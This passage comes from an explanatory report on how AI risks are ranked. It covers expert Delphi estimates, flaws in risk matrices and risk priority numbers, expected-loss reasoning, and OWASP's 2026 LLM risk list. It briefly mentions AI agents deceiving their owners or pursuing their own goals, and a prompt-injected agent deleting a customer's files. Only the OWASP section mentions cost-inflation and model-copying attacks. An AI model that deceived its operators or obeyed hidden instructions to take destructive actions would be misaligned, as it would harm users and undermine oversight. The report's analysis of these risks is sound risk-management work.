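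The choice of experts may also have affected the ratings. They specialise in AI risk, some volunteered, and each rated the subjects they knew best and perhaps worried about most. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. The published figures also average opinions that differed sharply on catastrophe. If one expert in five says 50% and the rest say zero, the average is 10%, even though no expert gave that estimate.

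### What forecasting tournaments add

Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The lowest figure in their own Delphi study is at least 14 times the highest of these. They attribute the gap partly to definitions, since one tournament counted an event as catastrophic only if it killed about 800 million people. A stricter definition should lower the probability, so the tournaments can't show whether the Delphi estimates are wrong, or by how much.

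Saeri and colleagues also write that their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms. This is weaker support than it sounds. They cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Its death threshold is a thousandth of theirs, and its financial threshold is twice theirs. Agreement to within a factor of ten would also allow a true figure of 2% where the experts said 20%.

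The argument that these risks have catastrophic tails is stronger than the support for these particular percentages. The grid example shows how a robustness failure could do enormous damage, and it doesn't rely on a survey. The study can't establish whether the chance is 5% or 0.05%, a difference that matters a great deal for spending. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe rather than measured frequencies, and they use 10% only as a reference point for comparing risks. They add that small changes to the scale could move a risk from one side of 10% to the other.

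The estimates do suggest that some categories are more dangerous than others, but the differences are modest. The highest is 21.5% and the lowest is above 5%, a ratio of a little over four. Within the robustness category alone, the possible losses differ by a factor of many millions. (The categories may look closer together than they are, because a different group of specialists rated each one.)

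### Severe risks and worrying risks

The experts' priorities differed from their severity ratings. Each of the 272 experts could choose the three risks from the full list that concerned them most. Overreliance and unsafe use of AI ranked eighth in this vote but twentieth by severity.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* ranks risks by their average severity. It numbers the severity levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), multiplies each number by its probability and adds the results. A risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm scores 2.55. Doing arithmetic on an ordinal scale has its own problems, and the average can also hide differences in the chance of catastrophe. Competitive dynamics and weapons both score 3.49, though the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of catastrophe and weapons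 a 21% chance.

Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations for the result on overreliance. People may have voted for risks that are prominent in public debate but outside their own field, or they may have cared about something the scale doesn't measure well. The second explanation fits a comment from one expert, who chose overreliance because people's judgement weakens gradually as they hand decisions to AI, and the loss becomes very hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI. The scale has levels for deaths, dollars and civil rights but none for a slow loss of competence. A company that sorted its risks only by severity score would put overreliance near the bottom, even though many of the specialists who supplied the scores were concerned about it.

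### Severity in recorded incidents

Incident records offer a check that doesn't depend on forecasts. The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts reported incidents into the repository's domains and separately rates how much harm each one did. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten come from the same framework as the Delphi scale, and the other three are psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Because the tracker labels domain and severity separately, users can see how severe the reported incidents in each domain were.

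In the resulting distribution, "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of the kind being rated. If the company's agent leaked the suppliers' bank details, the leak could be rated substantial for privacy and negligible for physical harm, so the same incident would appear at both ends of the chart. A domain with mostly negligible ratings may be mild, or its incidents may mostly cause kinds of harm other than those rated negligible.

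A language model assigns the ratings based on reports that people chose to submit. The MIT AI Risk Initiative states that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the initiative still treats the patterns as only indicative. The tracker also leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as job losses, which some Delphi experts were adding together. Records of past incidents also can't show how bad a category's worst case would be if it hasn't happened yet. For example, a misread prescription does no harm if a nurse corrects it in time, but a later one may kill a patient.

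### Separating harms from their sources

The difficulty arises partly because the 24 categories mix causes with effects. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) propose separating the two. They define a risk source as something that can give rise to a risk, and a harm as the resulting damage or loss. They think the MIT repository mixes the two because its domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations describes causes but is listed alongside effects.

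Their list of harms has two main branches. One covers direct harms from what an AI system produces or does, such as critical infrastructure failures, violent content, fraud or discrimination. The other covers indirect harms to third parties, such as pollution from making and running computer hardware.

They describe the source of a risk with five questions. RiskNet's causal tag also covers three of them: who or what caused the risk, whether it was caused on purpose, and whether it was caused before or after deployment. The other two are whether one part failed or parts that worked as intended combined badly, and whether the AI had a dangerous ability or lacked a necessary one.

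A robustness failure is the lack of a necessary ability, which Gipiškis and colleagues call an inadequacy. The source of the misread comma is therefore classified the same way in all three settings, as an inadequacy and a single, unintentional failure caused by an AI system. The harms are listed separately, as an economic loss for the shopper, an injury for the patient and an infrastructure failure for the cities. This makes it clear that a robustness failure isn't itself a harm and that its severity depends on what it leads to. Chin builds on this work and describes catastrophic risks by seven such dimensions, including intent and whether the AI succeeded or failed at its task.

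The separation has limits. Gipiškis and colleagues' list of harms still includes cyberattacks and deepfakes, which are ways of causing harm. They also admit that a source can be hard to classify, since a model that makes things up could have either a talent for fiction or an inability to tell the truth. More importantly, the kind of harm doesn't show how severe it is. "Economic harm" covers both the shopper's $20 and a $100 billion crash. Gipiškis and colleagues don't claim that the risks in their catalogue are equally likely or severe, and they leave it to users to analyse their own situations.

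### Sorting whole categories

A company that simplified its register by labelling each category "nuisance" or "catastrophe" could end up with useless or misleading labels. In the Delphi results, all 24 categories have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, so a 5% threshold would give them all the same label. With a 10% threshold and the figures with mitigations, AI pursuing its own goals would be a nuisance at 9%, while environmental harm would be a catastrophe at 12%. The electricity wasted by the looping query would then be in a more severe category than an agent that deceived its owners.

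The company would do better to grade a particular failure in a particular setting. It can sensibly assign a severity to "misreads decimal commas when ordering flour" or "misreads decimal commas when copying drug doses", but not to "misreads decimal commas" alone. It would also need to regrade each entry whenever the setting changed, for instance if it let its purchasing agent order medicines as well as office supplies.

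Categories still help people find remedies. One set of test documents with decimal commas would reveal the fault in the shop, the hospital and the control room, and one correction to the model might fix it in all of them. The shop could reasonably release the corrected model after an afternoon's testing, but the grid operator would want far more, including a check on the reserve figure that doesn't rely on the model.

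## What goes wrong when both are scored on one scale?

A company that has graded its failures one at a time still has to decide which to deal with first. Many organisations do this with a risk matrix, a grid that combines likelihood and severity into a single rating. When the risks range from inflated bills to mass death, the matrix can rank them in the wrong order. Ranking them by expected loss in dollars corrects some of these errors but leaves harder questions unanswered.

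### How a five-by-five matrix works

The engineers Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel studied how oil and gas companies use risk matrices. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of their paper, describes the usual steps. A company first chooses the grid's colours and size, most often five rows by five columns. It lists possible harmful events and estimates a probability and a loss for each. Each estimate falls into a range with a label and a score, and the two ranges determine the event's row and column. The company then deals with the events in the highest-rated cells first. Most companies require action to reduce any risk in a red cell.

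Many risk matrices multiply a likelihood score by an impact score. In a template for generative AI projects hosted by Nikhef, the Dutch institute for subatomic physics, each score runs from 1 to 5. A product of 1 to 5 is low, 6 to 10 is medium, 11 to 15 is high, and anything above that is critical or severe.

Two hypothetical risks show how scoring both kinds on one scale can go wrong. Nuisance A is a company's agents getting stuck 1,000 times a year and wasting $500 each time, for an expected loss of $500,000 a year. Hazard B is an accident that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion, for an expected loss of $10 million a year, 20 times that of A. An assessor could reasonably call A frequent and minor, and B rare and catastrophic.

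| Likelihood | Insignificant (1) | Minor (2) | Moderate (3) | Major (4) | Catastrophic (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (5) | 5 | 10 (A) | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Likely (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Possible (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Unlikely (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Rare (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (B) |

A scores 10, which is medium in the Nikhef template, and B scores 5, which is low. The matrix has reversed a twentyfold difference.

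This happens because the scores vary far less than the quantities they represent. A happens a million times as often as B, but its likelihood score is only 5 times as high. One occurrence of B costs 20 million times as much as one of A, but its severity score is only 2.5 times as high. As a result, A's combined risk score is twice B's, even though B's expected cost in dollars is 20 times A's.

The scores are ordinal, so they rank the levels without measuring the distance between them, and multiplying them has no defined meaning. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that people multiply the numbers that stand for "high risk" and "low severity", though nobody would try to multiply the words themselves.

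The top category is also a problem because it usually has no upper limit. JPT's example is a matrix in which losses of $20 million and $50 billion fall in the same category. On the grid above, no rare event can score more than 5, so B would still be rated low even if it cost $10 trillion.

Even the direction of the numbering can change which risk ranks as worse. Five of the 30 papers that Thomas and his co-authors examined gave the worst risks the lowest scores. Suppose A scores 5 for likelihood and 2 for severity, and a third risk scores 3 and 4. If 5 is the worst score, the third risk ranks as worse, because 3 × 4 = 12 and 5 × 2 = 10. If 1 is the worst score, A becomes 1 × 4 = 4 and the third risk becomes 3 × 2 = 6, so A ranks as worse because its product is lower.

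How an assessor groups events also changes the result. If the company recorded A as one yearly overspend of $500,000, its severity might rise to moderate and its score to 15, even though the company would lose the same amount. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes an ISO standard that lists a related limitation: users can't work out how many low risks equal a medium one.

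Some matrices assign a rating to each cell directly instead of multiplying. The matrix in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, from a pilot tool for AI projects in the Australian government, rates both an almost certain but minor risk and a rare but severe one as medium, so A and B would tie. The agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) tells officials to explain each rating and be clear about their assumptions. A reader of those explanations could at least see how different the two medium risks are.

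### Cox's results

The risk analyst Tony Cox made the best-known criticism of these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give two hazards the same rating even when one is far larger, which Cox calls range compression. It can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

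Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains the proofs, shows why no choice of colours can prevent every reversal. On a graph of probability against loss, risks with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a less probable event must cause a larger loss to match a more probable one. The borders between cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curve cuts across cells with different ratings. Some risks above the curve in a lower-rated cell therefore have a larger expected loss than risks below it in a higher-rated cell.

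Cox proposed three conditions that a sensible matrix should meet. Every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. A small increase in probability and loss shouldn't move a risk straight from the bottom category to the top. Risks of equal size should have the same colour, at least in the top and bottom categories. A 3×3 grid with three colours can meet these conditions in only one way, with green along the bottom row and left column, red in the top right cell, and yellow elsewhere.

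Reversals remain even on that grid. Suppose probability and loss are both measured from 0 to 1, where 1 is the largest possible loss. A risk with a probability of 0.30 and a loss of 0.95 is green and has an expected loss of 0.285. A risk at 0.35 on both scales is yellow, although its expected loss is only about 0.12.

The green bottom row matters most for catastrophic risks. It has to be green because it includes probabilities down to zero, so every cell in it contains some risks close to zero. In a 5×5 colouring that Krisper reproduces from Cox's work, any event with a likelihood below 40% is green, however severe. Someone who drew a grid to meet Cox's conditions would therefore still rate B as low.

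A risk matrix can do worse than chance when more severe hazards tend to be rarer. Vatanpour and colleagues describe Cox's example, a 2×2 grid that rates a hazard low if its frequency and severity are both low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Suppose that frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, that 0.5 divides low from high on each scale, and that risk is frequency times severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.70 and a frequency of 0.05 is rated medium, with a risk of 0.035. One with a severity of 0.40 and a frequency of 0.35 is rated low, but its risk is 0.14, four times as large. Under these assumptions, every medium hazard has a lower risk than every low one, so a manager who used the grid to pick the larger of the two would always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

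In a catalogue of frequent nuisances and rare catastrophes, the more serious hazards tend to be the less frequent ones. Vatanpour and colleagues say that risk management also produces this pattern, because it has made hazards with serious consequences less frequent.

They also looked for the problem in real data on 12 infections that blood transfusions could pass on in Canada. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, and the low category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix still put the low and medium risks in the right order. A reversal appeared only when they added artificial points based on a curve fitted to the data. The real data contained no high risks, probably because blood services had already reduced them, so the result is weak evidence that a matrix would correctly rank a list that includes a catastrophe.

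Matrices can also underrate nuisances. Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks scored on a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but the small leak is rated medium because each spill counts as negligible, while the large one is rated high. Over a week, the small leak spills 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the large one.

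Supporters value risk matrices mainly as an aid to discussion. Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that they have many limitations but finds them very effective for getting timely results in a facilitated workshop. Vatanpour and colleagues would also keep them, as long as the ratings inform decisions rather than drive them. Neither defence gives a company much reason to trust the order of a list that mixes operational nuisances with catastrophic risks. Thomas and his co-authors found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve decisions.

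### Multiplying three scores

Teams using failure mode and effects analysis, the engineering method behind Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures, traditionally rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) called this method "seriously flawed", partly because it treats ranks as quantities.

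*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) examined the method's use in two English hospitals. The method scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and the largest two are 900 and 1,000. Very different failures can share a number, since 24 combinations of scores give a result of 120. Raising severity by one point also has uneven effects, adding 64 to the number if the other two scores are both 8, but only 24 if they are 3 and 8.

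Quality Digest (2020) compares two manufacturing faults that both get 240 from multiplying their ratings for severity, probability and detection. The first is rated 10, 8 and 3. Inspectors catch most of the faulty products, but one that escapes can kill a customer. The second is rated 3, 8 and 10, so most of the faulty products reach customers and cause a minor annoyance.

Car makers used to deal with this by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number. AIAG (2019), an American car industry group, then announced that a new handbook written with its German counterpart would replace that number with "action priority", a table that gives most weight to severity, then to probability, and least to detection.

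Multiplied scores are still used for AI. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), the chipmaker NVIDIA's framework for advanced models, multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to get a score from 1 to 64. It calculates severity by adding points for how long a hazard lasts and how quickly it begins, and leaves out how many people it hurts. A very improbable hazard therefore scores at most 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, even if it would kill a million people. A highly probable looping query that comes and goes, starts rapidly, is hard to detect and happens at random would score 4 × 2 × 3 = 24.

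*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that it isn't clear how NVIDIA arrives at the score for each component. NVIDIA's own example gives a disinformation hazard a score of 49, which no combination of the points in the scoring table produces. But as another safeguard, NVIDIA puts any frontier model in its highest risk category from the start, which requires a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee.

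### Ranking by expected loss

Ranking by expected loss instead of by score corrects the order, putting B first at $10 million against A's $500,000. But if B's yearly chance were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, its expected loss would be only $100,000, and A would come first. The company may still have good reasons to deal with B first, even with the lower expected loss.

One reason is that the company can't be sure of B's probability. A and B have equal expected losses when B's chance is 1 in 20,000, and the company would need many thousands of years of records to tell whether the true chance is higher or lower. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that historical data can be sparse or absent, particularly for improbable but severe risks. Experts' estimates may then be necessary, but their limits for advanced AI haven't been studied enough.

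A small doubt about B's probability can change the order. Suppose the company is 95% confident that the chance is 1 in 100,000, but thinks there is a 5% possibility that it is 1 in 1,000. The average is then about 1 in 17,000, which gives B an expected loss of $595,000 and puts it first again. People who judge such chances by feel may underestimate them. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) cites research in which people treated probabilities of up to about 5% as if they were zero.

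The $10 billion figure is also uncertain. Some losses are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a larger loss falls only slowly as the loss grows. Suppose B costs at least $10 billion, and the chance that it costs more than a larger amount *x* is ($10 billion ÷ *x*)^α. A lower α means a heavier tail. For any α above 1, the average loss is α ÷ (α − 1) times $10 billion, which is $20 billion when α is 2 and $110 billion when α is 1.1.

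At a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, B overtakes A once α falls below 1.25. The company couldn't reliably tell an α of 1.1 from one of 1.4 using a few dozen past accidents. When α is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average, and the result depends entirely on the largest loss the company believes is possible.

### Ruin, irreversibility and harm to others

Better estimates would deal with uncertain probabilities and heavy tails, but even an accurate expected loss does not account for ruin. If 1,000 firms each face B at the original chance of 1 in 1,000, then in a typical year one firm loses $10 billion and the other 999 lose nothing. The average loss is $10 million, but no firm loses that amount. An insurer that covered all the firms could plan around the average, but a firm that goes bankrupt cannot recover in later years.

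A common way to allow for this is to assume that losing half of one's wealth is equally bad however rich one is. Under that assumption, if B has a probability of 1 in 100,000, a firm worth $20 billion should still rank A first, but a firm worth $10.01 billion should rank B first because B would leave it with only $10 million. Aversion to ruin therefore changes this ranking only when the loss would take nearly all of the firm's wealth.

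Wall argues that any measure of risk must include how the decision maker feels about the possible outcomes. Including those feelings doesn't always favour the graver risk. Wall's formula for how people weigh losses raises each loss to a power below 1, so a loss ten times as large feels less than ten times as bad. With the power of 0.7 from Wall's earthquake example, the original B scores 10,000 and A about 9,760, although their expected losses differ by a factor of twenty. The formula may describe how people choose without showing that their choices are good.

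Expected loss also gives equal weight to recoverable and permanent losses that have the same price. A happens about three times a day, so the company can try a fix, check the bill and try something else, but it gets no such practice with B. If B kills people, the loss is permanent, which is a reason to spend more on prevention than the dollar figure suggests.

The calculation may leave out harm to outsiders. A firm worth $2 billion can lose no more than that. At B's probability of 1 in 1,000, the owners' expected loss is at most $2 million, and the other $8 million falls on other people. If the firm counts only its own losses, it ignores most of the harm. Even if it counts everyone's losses, people can reasonably disagree about whether it may weigh its own savings equally against a danger to strangers who never agreed to it.

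### The case for a common scale

Giving catastrophic risks absolute priority, so that no nuisance could outweigh any chance of catastrophe, would avoid these comparisons but lead to absurd decisions. Reducing B's chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,001 lowers its expected loss by about one dollar a year. Under absolute priority, the company would have to buy that reduction before spending anything on A, even if doing so used up the whole budget. It would also have to neglect the wrong ventilator filter, because two deaths are not a catastrophe. It might never address its non-catastrophic risks, since almost any activity has some remote chance of ending in disaster.

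Money and staff time are limited, so a company makes trade-offs whether or not it writes them down. If it refuses to compare two risks, it still favours one of them in its budget, and nobody can check the reasoning. The University of Oxford's AI governance initiative (AIGI, 2025) reports on a meeting that favoured quantitative estimates wherever modelling is possible and recommended systematic qualitative modelling where risks can't be quantified. Quantitative estimates show how much harm to expect from a system, and whether a safeguard reduces the likelihood or the severity.

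A common scale is more useful for comparing safeguards than for ranking risks. Suppose a $5,000 limit on retries would prevent 90% of A's losses for a year, and a $40,000 inspection would halve the chance of B over the same year. If the chance of B is 1 in 100,000 without the inspection, the limit reduces expected loss by $450,000 and the inspection reduces it by $50,000. Both are worth buying because each saves more than it costs, even though A ranks far above B.

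*What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that working down a ranked list may not get the most benefit from a budget when the effects of different measures are correlated. For example, two safeguards against the same risk might both fail if an attacker stole one password. Each could deserve a high rank alone, but the second would add little protection once the first was in place.

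A company can also set a limit on severe losses and compare the risks within that limit by expected loss. Krisper describes a "risk appetite" that specifies how large a loss is tolerable at each probability. For example, the company might accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of any accident that costs the public over $1 billion. If B's probability is 1 in 1,000, it exceeds this limit, and the company would have to reduce it before comparing it with anything else. If B's probability is 1 in 100,000, it is within the limit, and the company can weigh spending on B against spending on A. This gives catastrophic risks a strong but not absolute priority, though someone still has to choose and defend the figures.

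### Faulty scores and different values

The matrix ranks A above the original B because of a flaw in the matrix itself. B would get the same score if it killed a thousand times as many people, so the score can't reflect anyone's view of how much those deaths matter. Scales that rise tenfold at each level reduce this kind of error, and better scales or actual estimates can correct it.

If B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, two people could agree on the probabilities, the losses and who would be harmed, and still rank A and B differently. One might put A first because its expected loss is larger, while the other might put B first because its harm is permanent and falls on strangers. They disagree about values, so more accurate measurement wouldn't settle the argument.

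A finished scale can hide such a judgement. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* rates both irreversible damage to ecosystems and a minister's loss of confidence in an agency as "severe". Placing them at the same level was a judgement, but an official who looks up the rating may take it for a measurement. The car industry also made a value judgement when it gave severity the most weight, but that one is easy to see and dispute.

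Wall considers colours and scores meaningless unless the decision maker has set them. That suits a company deciding how much of its own money to risk on operational nuisances, but with catastrophic risks, the people who could be hurt also have a claim to be heard. Wall mentions that an influential earlier definition of risk left preferences out so that the public could settle them through democratic politics.

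## Does ranking by recorded incidents favour frequent, cheap failures?

Likelihood scores are often guesses, and counting past failures seems a good way to replace them with facts. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, now does this for its list of the ten most critical risks in applications built on large language models. In the latest edition, released in August 2026, "unbounded consumption", which includes inflated computing bills, rose furthest, from tenth place to sixth (OWASP, 2026).

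### How much of unbounded consumption is a nuisance

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the entry from the previous edition, covers applications that let people run a model excessively and without control. This can cause loss of service, slower service, financial loss and theft of the model.

Only one of the entry's seven examples, "denial of wallet", is mainly about money. Like MITRE's cost harvesting, it runs up the victim's computing bill. Three others overload the system, for instance with unusually demanding queries. The remaining three help an attacker copy the model, either by collecting enough of its answers to train an imitation or by extracting information about its internal workings.

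Even the bills can be more than a nuisance, and OWASP warns that they could ruin a provider. TianPan.co's *Token Amplification* (2026) reports that charges on a leaked access key for Google's Gemini models reached $82,000 in 48 hours. A large firm could absorb that, but a start-up with three employees might not. It also describes experiments in which an attack multiplied the cost of a query by up to 658 while the agent still gave the right answer, so the user would have had no reason for suspicion. The attack also roughly halved service to other customers on the same hardware.

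As with cost harvesting, the harm from lost service depends on who needed the service. Theft of a model is mostly a commercial loss, unless the model could help someone build a weapon and the thief's copy lacks the original's safeguards. The entry therefore covers harms ranging from a nuisance to a possible step towards catastrophe, all under a single rank.

The looping query belongs here too. Eilon Cohen of the security firm Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that an agent caught in a loop can exhaust a budget just as an attacker can.

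### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

OWASP ranked its earlier lists by a vote of security practitioners. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to process the records, and that 6,639 had enough detail to sort.

According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), practitioners' votes make up three-quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents make up one-quarter. The project's leaders didn't want a single unusual year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. Respan (2026) explains that, at this weight, incidents can move an entry up or down a tier when they differ sharply from the votes, but can't reorder the whole list.

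The vote and the incident counts differed most over two entries. Prompt injection, in which text that a model reads makes it behave in ways its developer didn't intend, came first in the vote and stayed first, though it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation came near the bottom of the vote but near the top by incidents, and it rose from ninth to seventh.

The order depends on what OWASP averaged as well as on the weights. If it had averaged ranks, an entry that was first in the vote and eleventh by incidents would get 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and would rank below an entry that was second in both, which would get 2. Since prompt injection kept first place, OWASP probably combined scores that preserve the size of a lead. A big enough lead in the vote could then outweigh a very low incident count.

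### Why the entry rose

Unbounded consumption could have risen because of the incident data, the votes or a wider definition. The timing is evidence against a wider definition, because OWASP had already broadened the entry before it rose. In Respan's comparison of the three editions, the 2023 list had "model denial of service" in fourth place and "model theft" in tenth. OWASP merged them into unbounded consumption in the 2025 edition, but ranked the merged entry only tenth.

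OWASP changed the entry's emphasis in 2026 from denial of service to what it calls cost asymmetry, where an attacker can trigger very expensive computation while spending almost nothing. Invicti attributes the entry's rise to this change, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP attributed it to resources and costs. Both explanations concern how people think about the risk, which would affect the vote more directly than the number of incidents.

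Incident data probably weren't the main cause of unbounded consumption's rise either. Invicti identifies prompt injection and misinformation as the two entries where votes and incidents diverged enough for the data to matter. The vote is therefore the most likely explanation, though the data may have helped if the vote put unbounded consumption nearly level with the entries it overtook. Separate vote and incident scores for each entry would settle the question.

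A higher rank doesn't necessarily mean a greater danger. Unbounded consumption rose four places by overtaking four other entries, including improper output handling, which fell from fifth to tenth. Advait Patel, a security engineer who runs another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that this fall was only "a relative move on a crowded list".

The 2026 list is therefore weak evidence that incident counts raise the ranking of cost problems. The counts had a clearer effect on the ranking of misinformation, whose harms also range widely. In Invicti's example, a model reports a security flaw that doesn't exist and an engineer wastes three hours looking for it. An agent with permission to change live systems could do real damage by making the same kind of mistake.

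### The defence effect

OWASP says the count of prompt injections is low because security teams work hard to stop them, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). OWASP calls this the "defense effect".

Suppose attackers attempt prompt injection 10,000 times and defences stop 99%, which leaves 100 incidents. They attempt a less familiar attack 400 times and defences stop half, which leaves 200. The second attack looks twice as important by incident count, but if companies stopped defending against prompt injection, they could face 10,000 incidents from it instead of 100.

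Whether this makes the count misleading depends on the decision it is used for. A company with extra money might well spend it on the less familiar attack, because more of those attempts are getting through. But a company deciding which defences to keep needs to know what would happen without them, which the incident count doesn't measure. The same applies to graver hazards. If the company with the purchasing agent checks every order for precursor chemicals and has never supplied a weapon-maker, the lack of incidents is not a reason to stop checking.

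Strong defences could explain why a risk has few recorded incidents, but so could the risk being small. Invicti writes that low incident counts mean the defences are working, but the counts alone can't establish that. Researchers could test the idea by counting blocked attempts, or by comparing companies with strong defences to those with weak ones.

The way people sort incidents could also have lowered the count for prompt injection. As Respan describes it, the "excessive agency" entry covers damaging actions by a model, whatever caused them. If a hidden instruction caused an agent to delete a customer's files, someone classifying the incident might reasonably file it under excessive agency instead of prompt injection.

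Practitioners have a reason to worry about prompt injection that doesn't depend on incident counts. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so each defence makes the attack less likely without ruling it out.

### What gets into the record

Counting incidents gives every record the same weight. Suppose the purchasing company recorded 40 looping queries that cost $300 each and one sale of precursor chemicals to someone building a weapon. Looping queries would rank first by 40 to 1, although together they cost only $12,000.

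Invicti, ReversingLabs and Respan all describe how OWASP weighted votes against incidents, but none mentions a weight for severity. Severity could be weighted in principle. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset of 7,725 entries sorted by OWASP's categories, has a severity field with five levels, from "info" to "critical". But numbering those levels from 1 to 5 would understate the differences in harm, as it does in a risk matrix. The 40 looping queries would still total 40 points, compared with 5 for the chemical sale.

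The smallest failures may never be recorded. A company whose agent gets stuck usually pays the bill and fixes the agent, and has no reason to report the failure to a public database. Vulnerability databases mostly cover flaws in products, which researchers have an incentive to find and publish. Public records therefore favour failures that are both common and visible to outsiders, which are not necessarily the cheap ones.

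Some recorded incidents involve no harm. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* counts real attacks as incidents, along with newly disclosed vulnerabilities, researchers' demonstrations and red-team findings. The dataset has an entry for each attack in an NVIDIA testing tool. This breadth helps people design tests, but a ranking based on these entries partly measures what researchers chose to study.

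Sorting the records can introduce other biases. OWASP left out 1,075 records (14% of the total) because they lacked detail, and these may differ from the rest. For example, an incident that embarrassed a company might have a shorter public description. Automated classifiers can also make mistakes, which is why MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study comparing eight language models with expert reviewers.

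### Catastrophes that haven't happened

Even if none of the 6,639 incidents was a catastrophe, catastrophes could still be likely enough to matter, as a short calculation shows.

If the incidents were independent and each had the same chance, *p*, of becoming a catastrophe, the chance that none of them did would be (1 − *p*)^6,639. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3 ÷ 6,639, or 1 in 2,200, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound, because if *p* were any larger, a record with no catastrophes would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

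If a catastrophe costs $100 billion, a chance of 1 in 2,200 gives an expected loss of about $45 million per incident. The table shows how the result changes for smaller values of *p*.

| Chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe | Chance of seeing none in 6,639 incidents | Expected loss per incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,200 | 5% | $45 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 51% | $10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 94% | $1 million |
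| 1 in 1 million | 99% | $100,000 |

The $45 million is an upper limit, and the true figure could be close to zero. But even if only one incident in a million were a catastrophe, the expected loss from catastrophe per incident would be more than the $82,000 Gemini bill. Showing with the same confidence that the expected loss was below $82,000 would take about 3.7 million incidents without a catastrophe.

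If a tenth of the same 6,639 records belonged to one category of failure, the margin of error on that share would be less than one percentage point, under the same assumptions. Incident data can therefore be enough to rank frequent failures fairly precisely while leaving the expected loss from catastrophe uncertain by a factor of hundreds or more. Anyone who takes the absence of recorded catastrophes to mean zero risk will rank the frequent failures first.

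These figures assume that incidents are independent, but one flaw in a popular product can produce many records. If the 6,639 incidents came from only 500 separate causes, and all incidents with the same cause would have the same outcome, the upper bound would be 3 ÷ 500, or 1 in 167. The expected loss could then be as high as $600 million per cause.

Incidents also differ in how likely they are to become catastrophes. A researcher's demonstration on a test system has almost no chance of becoming one, so thousands of such records would add to the total without showing that real failures are safe. The chance also changes over time. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat tools when OWASP began its list, but that by 2026 agents with memory, permissions and access to other software had become normal. The lack of catastrophes from chatbots is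 therefore poor evidence about agents that can place orders.

Underreporting creates a bias in the opposite direction, because people often fail to report minor incidents, but hardly anyone could miss a $100 billion catastrophe. If there were 600,000 incidents and none was catastrophic, the bound on the chance per incident would fall to 1 in 200,000. The yearly risk wouldn't fall in proportion, because there would also be many more incidents. A company or government needs that yearly figure to decide how much to spend, and the calculation doesn't provide it.

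### The case for incident data

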